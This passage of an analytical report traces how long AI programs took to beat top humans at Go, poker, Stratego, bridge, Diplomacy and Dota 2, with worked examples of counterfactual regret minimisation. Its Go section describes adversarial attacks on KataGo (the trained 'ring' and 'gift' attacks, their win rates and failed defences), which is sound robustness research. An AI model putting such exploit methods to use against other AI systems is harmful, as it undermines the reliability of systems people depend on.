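The forecast was remarkably accurate, but mostly by luck. The line describes a steady decline in handicap, but the handicap stayed at four stones for three and a half years and then dropped suddenly. Repeating the exercise in spring 2015, with the four-stone wins of March 2014 and March 2015 added, would have given 2019, so more evidence made the forecast worse. The forecast also depends on which wins are included. If only wins over 9-dans count, which is fairer because the opponents are then about equally strong, the 2012 line reaches an even game in about 2018.

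The Ing prizes allow a test on older data. A line through the four prizes that programs won between 1991 and 1997 has almost the same slope, 0.95 stones a year, and predicts even games in 2009 with the young trainees, who played at about 6-dan amateur level. In 2015, Zen won two games out of three against one amateur of that rank and lost a match to another, Franz-Josef Dickhut. The forecast, made 12 years ahead, was about six years too early.

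The handicap fell after the stall because the method changed, which helped other programs as well as AlphaGo. Zen had been at four stones for four years when it first beat a professional with three, on 23 March 2016, eight days after Lee's match ended. It won with two stones that June. In November, eight months after the three-stone win, it won an even game against Cho Chikun, although it lost the match 2–1. In March 2017 Zen and Tencent's FineArt each beat Ryo Ichiriki, a 7-dan, in even games.

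Over the long run, new methods arrived often enough that programs gained about a stone a year on average. Every version of the line fitted to the 2008–2015 games gives a date for even games between 2015 and 2019, and a forecaster could reasonably have offered that range. But nothing in the handicap record showed that neural networks would arrive in time, and without them the stall could have lasted much longer.

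Differences in hardware also make the results harder to compare. One event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan. Some of the apparent jump came from a better-funded team using more computers.

### A ring of stones that beats KataGo

Line C requires that people can no longer find an exploit, and Go regressed on this measure. People had exploited Go programs long before. In 1998 Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur, gave the program The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won. According to Computer-go.info, someone who plays one program persistently can improve their results against it by nine stones or more, though the random element in Monte Carlo programs made it harder, but not impossible, to set traps for them.

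KataGo, the open-source program that many professionals train with, learned by self-play and combines neural networks with tree search. Wang and colleagues trained programs to attack it, using only games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During search, these attackers used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won on a technicality, by leading KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules that computers use. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so they trained another attacker against KataGo with that rule added.

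The new attacker found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a closed ring, and meanwhile surrounds that ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and make the ring safe with a move or two. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until the move before.

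Deeper search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. It won 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, 82% at a million, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, copied the attack himself and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving a bot nine stones, the same handicap MoGo needed against a professional in 2008. Other people then used the attack against FineArt, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

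### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped beating versions that used even a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, it started winning again, taking 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move.

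Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's defence and two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they trained a new Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

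The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program. The third column gives the number of positions examined per move. About 64 are enough to make KataGo's December 2023 network superhuman.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
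| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. The attack does not involve rings of stones.

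Each defence worked well against the attacks that the program had trained on. The May 2024 network had trained against both the gift attack and the latest ring attack, but a further variant still beat it more often than not. The variants differ mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and humans find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one did not carry over reliably to the next. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played it before. That rules out the convolutional network as the cause and leaves self-play as the most likely one, since a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely meet such rings.

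The defences did make attacks harder. The attackers in the table mostly win less often than the original attacker did against the undefended KataGo, and one almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think a program trained on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually become safe, though in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

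People disagree about what this says about the programs' strength. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post, argues from the ring attack that the programs shouldn't be called superhuman. One comment under it asks whether KataGo has a bug or two that more training would remove, or many errors that will keep leading to new exploits. Later results fall between the two. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence work, Wu points out that even the attacks on the vision transformer are ring attacks. So most of the successes come from one persistent weakness, though the gift attack is an exception. Calling KataGo superhuman in ordinary games seems right, because nobody beats it on even terms by playing well, but a person can still beat it by exploiting its errors.

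### The state of Go in 2026

In August 2026 Ke Jie said on a livestream that the best Go programs can now be beaten by playing dumb, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He described using confusing moves to lead the program along until it collapses, and said people win this way even after giving it nine stones. He also said he would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known the trick. Nobody can check that, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match, but the ring has worked on several programs with a similar design. His remarks fit what Pelrine did in 2023, though they are not a controlled test of the newest KataGo network.

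Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in July 2026, with two extra stones, was different. He played sound, cautious Go, avoiding fights and protecting his early lead, and won the second game by 4½ points and the last by 11½, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had lost the first game because of one slightly inaccurate move, the 90th, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat it, which is wrong because a human had beaten it more than three years earlier.

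If the straight line had continued to July 2026, programs would be giving the best humans about 11 stones. Judging by Shin's result, the real figure in slow games is around two, but he had far more time than KataGo, so it would probably be somewhat larger with equal time. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent. If that is roughly right, programs had little room left to improve on this scale once they had passed the best humans.

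Go therefore passed line B in May 2017 and remains an open case on line C. By December 2026, the lag to line C was at least 18 years and eight months, counted from MoGo's win on the small board.

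## How long did poker and other hidden-information games take?

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hold cards that their opponents can't see. This matters more than the size of the game. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 10^160 decision points for two-player no-limit hold'em and about 10^170 for Go, so they are similar in size. Yet when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, the only program that had played top professionals at this form of poker had lost.

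In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet in four rounds, one before the first shared cards and one after each stage. They can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. The pot goes to the last player who hasn't folded, or to the best five-card hand if several players remain. Two players must place bets, called the small and big blinds, before they see their cards. In limit hold'em all bets have a fixed size, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

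### Why looking ahead fails when cards are hidden

A chess program looks some moves ahead, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best one. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. Suppose player 1 chooses in secret, and then player 2 chooses. A program playing as player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes player 2 will follow the equilibrium strategy of picking each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the program can pick rock every time, and an opponent who notices can win every game by playing paper.

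The program wrongly gives the position after "rock" a fixed value. The value depends on how often player 1 picks rock, because that determines player 2's best reply. Poker has the same problem. If a player makes big bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will fold to every big bet and the hand will earn little. A program therefore has to work out how it would play every hand it could be holding, not just the one it has.

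### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The usual method for finding such a strategy is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself many times. For each option at each decision, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that option would have done than the mix of options the program actually used.

In a tiny example of poker, player 1 has an ace or a queen with equal chance, and player 2 always has a king. Both players know this, but player 2 can't see player 1's card. Each puts one chip in the pot. Player 1 can check, in which case they compare cards, or bet one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold or add a chip to call. Player 1 should always bet with the ace, so the only open questions are how often player 1 should bluff with the queen and how often player 2 should call.

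Each round of CFR has four steps:

1. At each decision, choose every option with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, choose all options equally often.
2. Calculate what each option would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Weight each case by how often chance and the opponent's play would lead to it.
3. Subtract what the current mix earns. The difference is the option's regret for this round.
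4. Add it to the option's total.

In round 1, every probability is one half. With the queen, checking loses one chip. Bluffing wins one chip if player 2 folds and loses two if player 2 calls, for an average of −0.5. Choosing between them with equal probability averages −0.75, so the regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking.

Player 2 faces a bet from every ace but only half of the queens, so the ace has weight 1 and the queen ½. Each deal is equally likely, so its probability can be left out. Calling earns −2 × 1 + 2 × ½ = −1, and folding earns −1 × 1 − 1 × ½ = −1.5. Mixing the two equally earns −1.25, so the regret is +0.25 for calling and −0.25 for folding.

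| Round | Chance of bluffing | Chance of calling | Total regret afterwards: bluff, check | Total regret afterwards: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, −2.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.50, 1.00 | 0.25, −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.50, 1.00 | 0.25, −1.00 |

The strategies keep swinging back and forth, but their averages settle. After ten rounds, player 1 has bluffed with 24% of queens on average and player 2 has called 57% of bets. In the exact solution, player 1 bluffs with a third of queens and player 2 calls two thirds of bets. A bet then comes from an ace three times as often as from a queen, so calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding. Bluffing with the queen also loses one chip on average, the same as checking, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

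In two-player games where one side wins what the other loses, the players' average strategies always approach a Nash equilibrium, which cannot lose in the long run if the players alternate seats. There is no such guarantee with three or more players.

### Two players and fixed bets

Luck affects poker results even more than it affects short backgammon matches, so researchers report margins over many hands, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizeable margin, and a player who folded every hand in a two-player game would lose 750 mbb.

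| Date | Program and game | Hands | Program's margin (mbb per hand) | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Polaris, two players, fixed bets | 3,990 | −10 | not significant |
| July 2008 | Polaris, two players, fixed bets | 6,000 | +32 | about one standard error |
| April–May 2015 | Claudico, two players, free bets | 80,000 | −92 | at the 90% level, not at 95% |
| November–December 2016 | DeepStack, two players, free bets | 44,852 | +492 | over four standard errors |
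| January 2017 | Libratus, two players, free bets | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
| 2019 | Pluribus, six players, free bets | 10,000 | +48 | p = 0.028 |

The University of Alberta tested its poker program Polaris with duplicate matches. Two humans played the program at the same time in separate rooms, and each human received the cards that the program held against the other. Adding the two results cancels much of the luck of the deal. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports that in 2007 the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami won two sessions, lost one and drew one, finishing $395 ahead with a $10 big blind.

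In the 2008 rematch, Polaris won three sessions, lost two and drew one against a team from the coaching site Stoxpoker. Harris (2008) reports in *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* that the new version could identify which common strategy an opponent was using and switch its own to counter it. Johanson (2016) calls the win the first computer victory over professionals in a meaningful poker match in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*.

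The win was weak evidence that Polaris was the better player. The session scores in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* add up to a $195,000 lead for Polaris, or 195 big blinds. The page gives no significance test, but later duplicate matches between programs suggest a standard error of about 30 mbb per hand over 6,000 hands. A program as good as the humans would do at least this well about one time in seven.

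Seven years later, another Alberta program, Cepheus, came close to perfect play in the same game. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) defined "close enough" by imagining an opponent who knows the best counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Even this opponent couldn't reliably show that a program's strategy was imperfect if the program lost less than about 1 mbb a hand. Cepheus loses at most 0.986 mbb a hand.

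The game has 1.4 × 10^13 distinct decision points, and storing two numbers for each option would have taken 262 terabytes. Compression cut this to 11 terabytes. Cepheus also used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero. In the small game above, without CFR+, folding has a regret total of −2.25 after round 2, and player 2 doesn't fold again until round 7, whereas with CFR+ player 2 folds in round 4. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers.

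Bowling and colleagues also measured how far earlier programs were from perfect play. The best possible opponent would win 235 mbb a hand from the 2008 Polaris. Cepheus, which doesn't look for opponents' weaknesses, wins only 22 from it. So Polaris beat professionals despite large weaknesses that they didn't find in a few thousand hands. KataGo also had a large weakness in Go, but someone found it.

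### Two players and free bets

Letting players choose their bet sizes multiplies the number of decision points by more than 10^140, leaving too many for CFR to cover directly. Programs therefore solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the programs treated it as one of the allowed sizes.

Claudico, built at Carnegie Mellon by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, worked this way. It played four leading specialists in this form of poker at a Pittsburgh casino in 2015. Ganzfried (2015) gives an example of the rounding in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*. If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes in the simplified game were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as no bet one time in six. Its count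 of the chips in the pot could then be wrong. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly half its chips, because its count of the pot was far too low. It needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against the opponent's actual cards.

Adding more bet sizes could not fix this, because the simplified game still had to fit in memory. The solution was to calculate more of the strategy during the hand. Claudico already recalculated its strategy for the last betting round, and Doug Polk, one of its opponents, thought that was the strongest part of its play.

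DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, recalculated its strategy at every decision. It worked out what to do with each hand it could be holding, looking only a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what came after. This avoided the rock-paper-scissors mistake because the network's inputs included how likely each player was to hold each possible hand, so its estimates depended on how both players had been playing. Each decision took less than five seconds on one graphics card.

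Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online, and 11 finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant margin. Raw results over 3,000 hands are far too noisy to show this, so Moravčík and colleagues used a method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck. When a lucky card falls, AIVAT subtracts the program's estimate of how much that card was worth. Good and bad luck cancel on average, so this doesn't favour either side even if the estimates are poor. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands.

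The main objection to this result is the quality of the opponents. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) points out that the opponents did not specialize in two-player poker. Their incentives were also weak, since only the top three players won prizes and the largest was 5,000 Canadian dollars. The margin of 492 mbb, nearly ten times what professionals consider sizeable, probably reflects weak opposition more than perfect play.

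In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played four specialists for 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000, and beat each of them. Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had been on the team that beat an earlier program, Claudico, in 2015. Libratus followed a stored strategy in the early betting rounds. From the third round onwards it recalculated its strategy, and did so again after each unexpected bet. Each night it also worked out replies to the opening bet sizes that its opponents had used most and its stored strategy covered badly.

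In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, Libratus's stored strategy alone lost by 8 mbb a hand, with a margin of error of 15. With recalculation, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

The result surprised poker players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a recollection that people had taken the 2015 match as proof that programs were no threat. The professionals left intending to make more overbets, bets larger than the pot. Claudico had done this in 2015, sometimes betting 20,000 chips into a pot of 500.

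Poker AI took just over eight and a half years to go from fixed to freely chosen bet sizes, measured from Polaris's win on 6 July 2008 to the end of the Libratus match on 30 January 2017.

### Six players

With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy is not safe. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player calculates a different one, they can end up next to each other. Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped trying to find an equilibrium and tried to build a program that beat professionals.

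Searching to the end of a hand, as Libratus did, also becomes too slow with more players, so their new program, Pluribus, searched only part of the way. It then assumed that each player could choose among four ways of playing on: Pluribus's stored strategy, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This deals with the rock-paper-scissors problem, because a strategy that always picks rock now does badly against an opponent who can switch to paper. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that the shorter search cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Computing the stored strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

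Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in poker winnings, played Pluribus five at a time in the main test, which lasted 12 days. Pluribus won 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. A one-sided test, which counts only the chance of doing this well by luck, gives a p value of 0.028. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a second test, one human at a time played five copies of Pluribus, for a total of 10,000 hands. Pluribus won 32 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 15. Luck alone would produce two results this good about once in 500 tries, so Pluribus was very likely the stronger player, although the size of its edge is uncertain.

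The professionals played 13 more hands after the 10,000 that Brown and Sandholm had planned to count. The program won about 33 big blinds in those hands, and including them would have raised its margin from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb per hand. AIVAT cut the variance about ninefold, so without it the researchers would have needed about 90,000 hands for the same precision. Brown and Sandholm suggest that the program's steady results show the humans had found no weakness in it. The steadiness is weak evidence, because the difference between the first and second halves of the test has a standard error of about 50 mbb per hand.

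### What Pluribus left out

Every player started every hand with 100 big blinds so that Brown and Sandholm could treat each hand as a separate sample. In an ordinary cash game, players can top up to that amount between hands, but winners keep their larger stacks. The matches against Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus also reset stacks every hand, to 200 big blinds. Resetting very likely helps the program, because it needs to prepare for only one stack size.

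The test also had no tournament payouts, which change the best strategy. Suppose three players with equal stacks remain in a tournament that pays $50, $30 and $20, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to their chips. Each player's expected prize is $33.33. A player who goes all-in and knocks out an opponent holds two thirds of the chips and has an expected prize of $43.33, a gain of $10. A player who loses gets $20, a loss of $13.33. An all-in bet is therefore profitable only if the player wins more than 57% of the time, compared with 50% in a cash game, ignoring the blinds. A program trained for cash games would take too many of these risks.

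Neither gap looks very hard to close. In 2020 Brown and colleagues at Facebook described ReBeL, a two-player program that could calculate a strategy for any stack size in seconds. It beat Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. But no program has beaten top professionals in a published match at a full table with uneven stacks and tournament prizes.

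Language models have played poker mainly against each other. In October 2025, nine of them played no-limit hold'em for five days on the site PokerBattle.ai, and OpenAI's o3 won the most money. Each played about 3,800 hands. If their results were as noisy as those of the professionals who played Pluribus, each model's margin had a standard error of about 120 mbb a hand, so the order of the top finishers is weak evidence of which model played best. In February 2026, Google added two-player poker to Game Arena, its series of public contests between models. Neither event tested whether a language model could beat professionals.

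Poker reached line A (beating top players at the full game) in 2019, if the full game is a six-player cash game and resetting the stacks for each hand counts as a minor restriction. Pluribus had finished its matches by the end of May that year, just under 11 years after Polaris's 2008 win. Moving from limit to no-limit betting took more than eight and a half of those years. Moving from two players to six took only a little over two, mostly because the same team already had the main tools.

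After 18 years and five months, poker is still an open case on line B, which allows the machine no remaining help. Only the two-player game with fixed bets has reached line C (no exploits left), six and a half years after Polaris's win. Outsiders can't search Pluribus for weaknesses as they did with KataGo, because Brown and Sandholm withheld its code to prevent cheating in commercial poker.

### Stratego

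In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on a board and try to capture the other's flag. A player learns the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights one of their own. Stratego has much more hidden information than hold'em, where an opponent can have only about a thousand different pairs of cards.

In April 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games of Stratego on the website Gravon and rose to third place in the site's all-time ranking. DeepMind called its paper *Mastering the Game of Stratego*, but the program had not played a match against a world champion. In November 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* introduced Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated human player in Stratego's history by a large margin. Ataraxos used far less computing power than earlier programs because it combined self-play with search during the game. The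 same methods produced a program that beat three multiple-time world champions at Barrage, a shorter version with eight pieces a side.

Stratego doesn't fit the definition of a lag well. DeepNash played the full game but not against the strongest opponents, and AI beat top players at the short version at about the same time as the full one. Ataraxos beat a champion about three years and seven months after DeepNash's run, but Line B is still open because that win has not been repeated.

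The path was even shorter for Generals.io, a smaller online strategy game in which players see only the part of the map near their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics cards. In a two-month test, it came first in all ten weekly rankings of the public one-against-one ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. If the players were equally good, a score of 32–18 or better would occur about 3% of the time, and 189–67 essentially never. Far fewer people play Generals.io seriously than play poker, so its best human players are probably further from perfect play than poker's.

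### Bridge

Bridge is a game for two pairs of partners. The players first bid to set a contract, a target number of tricks, and partners use their bids to tell each other about their cards. One player, the declarer, then tries to make the contract by playing their own cards and their partner's, while the other pair defends.

In March 2022 the French company NukkAI set its bridge program NooK against eight world champions in Paris. NooK and the champions played the same deals as declarer, always in the same contract and against a pair of computer defenders. The match covered 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, and NooK had the better score in 67 sets. A result this lopsided would be practically impossible if the sides were equal.

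The match left out most of what makes bridge a partnership game, since there was no bidding and NooK never had to defend or cooperate with a partner. Bidding is hard for programs because the rules require each pair to explain its bidding agreements to its opponents, and a program that develops its own signals through self-play may have agreements that nobody can put into words.

No program is on record as beating a leading pair at the full game of bridge, so bridge is still an open case on all three lines. By December 2026, its lag was at least four years and eight months.

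### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Promises are not binding, and an army usually needs another player's support to make progress. The version without negotiation is easier for a program.

Facebook's researchers started with the silent version of Diplomacy. In 2020 their program ranked 23rd of 1,128 players on a website for the game. In 2022 two versions of a later program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both scored higher on average than any human who played more than two games. Self-play alone had not been enough, because a program that learns only by playing copies of itself can develop habits that human players don't share. Diplodocus therefore learned to win while staying close to the way people play.

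Cicero, from the same company (by then called Meta), also negotiated with other players. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 anonymous games online against 82 people, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It first planned its moves, then used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

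Cicero was good, but its opponents were whoever had joined an online league, and the short rounds left little time for the long negotiations that expert games depend on. Researchers tested it again in 2024, in two dozen games with human players. It kept outplaying them, mainly through better tactics. Negotiation, which the silent version of the game leaves out, is still its weakest area, and it was poor at persuading or deceiving people.

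Programs first played Diplomacy with conversation within months of clearly winning at the silent version, but there is no record of one beating a field of the world's best players at normal speed. Diplomacy therefore remains an open case even on line A, with a lag of more than four years between the Diplodocus tournament and December 2026.

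## Were the restrictions in Dota 2 and similar team games ever lifted?

OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions on its Dota 2 program within ten months of its first public five-a-side games, but kept the biggest one, the small hero pool. Tencent got further in Honor of Kings, a similar game.

Dota 2 and similar team games are called MOBAs, short for multiplayer online battle arenas. A match starts with a draft, in which the two teams take turns choosing heroes, and no hero can appear twice. A bad draft can lose a team the match before the fighting begins. The ten heroes then fight for about 45 minutes on a map with the teams' bases in opposite corners. Each side has a steady stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, that march towards the enemy base. Heroes earn gold by killing enemies and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near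 its own units and buildings.

### From one hero to five

OpenAI's first Dota program played one against one. On 11 August 2017 it beat Dendi on the main stage of The International, the game's annual world championship. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the program had also gone unbeaten that week against other leading professionals, including SumaiL, the best one-on-one player in the world. The rules were standard for one-on-one tournaments, but Mineski's *TI7* (2017) reports that both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend.

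Visitors to the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the program, and some found ways to beat it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three. Some players lured the program's creeps into chasing them around the map until the program's undefended tower fell. Others bought two cheap items that made them fast enough to get an early kill. The third was an early attack with Shadow Fiend's main spell, which only very skilled players could land. So even in this tiny version of the game, the program was far from reaching line C (no exploits left).

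OpenAI Five, the five-a-side program, also learned by self-play, starting from random behaviour. Copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. Training rewarded the copies for winning and for things that usually lead to winning, such as earning gold, and made actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected.

Playing in a team adds the problem of who should get the credit. Berner and colleagues handled this with a setting called team spirit, written τ. If a hero earns reward ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

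r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ at 0, the first hero keeps all 10. With τ at 0.5, it receives 6 and each teammate receives 1. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI started with a low τ so that each hero could learn which of its own actions led to rewards, then raised it to 1 during training.

By 6 June 2018 OpenAI Five could beat a team of OpenAI employees and a team from the audience. OpenAI (2018) puts the employees at about the 46th percentile of players. The program then won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile, and did the same against a semi-professional team at the 99th. OpenAI aimed to beat top professionals that August, with a limited set of heroes as the only restriction.

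### The restrictions that fell quickly

| Date | Opponents | Result | Gone by then | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2017 | Dendi | won | – | one player a side, one hero |
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience members | won 4–0 | one player a side | same five heroes for both teams; no wards, Roshan or invisibility; banned items; extra couriers |
| 5 August 2018 | commentators and former professionals | won 2–1 | fixed heroes; bans on wards, Roshan and invisibility | 18 heroes, banned items, extra couriers |
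| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | lost both games | extra couriers | 18 heroes, banned items |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | won 2–0 | most item bans | 17 heroes, no items that control several units |

Wards are items that reveal part of the map, and Roshan is a powerful monster that teams kill for a valuable reward. Both are central to professional play. OpenAI added them in about a month, although many commenters had expected it to take another year. OpenAI also slowed the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, much closer to a human's.

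Couriers carry items from the shop to the heroes. In a normal game in 2018, each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill. In OpenAI's version, every hero had its own indestructible courier, so the program's heroes could keep receiving healing items and attacking without going home to recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) acknowledges that many observers thought this change made it a different game.

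On 5 August the program, with extra couriers, won 2–1 against five players at the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. The draft probably helped it a lot. The program could estimate its chance of winning with any combination of heroes, so its developers ran this estimate for every possible match-up and searched for the best picks (OpenAI, 2018). After the first draft it gave itself a 95% chance, while human observers thought the teams were about even, and it won in under 22 minutes. In the third game the audience chose its heroes, and it gave itself a 2.9% chance and lost. The human team had spent years learning to draft from the full hero pool but had little practice with the restricted one, so the score probably overstates how well the program played after the draft.

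OpenAI removed the extra couriers six days before The International, where the program lost both its games after staying competitive for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. OpenAI did not think the courier change had caused the losses, and Berner and colleagues' list of matches supports this. The program was not yet good enough even with the extra couriers. On 9 August, when they were still in place, it had won the first of three private games against Team Secret, one of the world's best teams, and lost the other two.

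### The win over OG

Between October 2018 and February 2019, OpenAI Five won all ten of its private games against three professional teams, Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance. It then beat OG 2–0 in public on 13 April, eight months after OpenAI's original target date. An equally strong team would win all 12 games only about once in 4,000 attempts. Tencent counts eight games, the first two against each team, because each series was officially over at 2–0.

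This is better evidence than the OG match alone, though OpenAI chose the opponents. OG were the reigning champions, but one ranking had them 11th in the world at the time, according to Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher writing the day after the match. He didn't think this mattered much, because the program had improved steadily with more training and could probably have passed the top teams too.

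OpenAI (2019) also credits training for the turnaround since August. The winning version used eight times as much computing power and played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself, up from about 10,000. It beat the August version in 99.9% of games, but OpenAI warns that these games used a newer edition of Dota that the August version had never trained on.

OpenAI used a technique it called surgery to keep training the same program as restrictions fell. Whenever the developers added an item or hero, or enlarged the network, they converted the old network into a new one that behaved the same way where possible, then continued training. They did this more than 20 times in ten months. Surgery also let them keep up with changes to the game itself, such as a new version they adopted eight days before the OG match. One of these changes reworked the hero Lich so heavily that OpenAI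 dropped him, reducing the pool from 18 heroes to 17.

For the OG match, OpenAI still left out the items that control several units, to avoid the extra engineering. Scripts bought the program's equipment, picked which abilities to improve, chose which items to keep at hand and steered the courier. Berner and colleagues say they had gradually handed such decisions to the network, but each handover took work and carried risks. For example, the network might try a new action a few times, do badly and never use it again.

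By the test in section one, the scripts are not much of a restriction, because they leave the human team's options unchanged. They are part of the player, like the book of stored openings in a chess program. The missing items are a restriction, like the small hero pool, because humans would gain from having them back.

### Four days against the public

After the match, OG's captain, N0tail, said that his team would win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. He thought the program had weaknesses in handling the hidden parts of the map. Irpan also expected somebody to find a trick that beat it.

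The public games of 18 to 21 April tested this. The program won 7,215 of the 7,257 games, or 99.4%. But its opponents abandoned 3,140 of them, sometimes straight after the draft, and Berner and colleagues counted all of those as wins. In the finished games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Since players tend to leave when they are losing, the true win rate probably lies between the two.

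Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat the program at least once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team was responsible for ten of the program's 42 losses. Because almost every other team lost all its games, those ten wins look more like a repeatable method than luck. Nobody had time to find out how well such a method would keep working, because OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the program from competition.

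### How many line-ups there are

For a pool of n heroes, the line-up count from section one is

C(n, 10) × C(10, 5)

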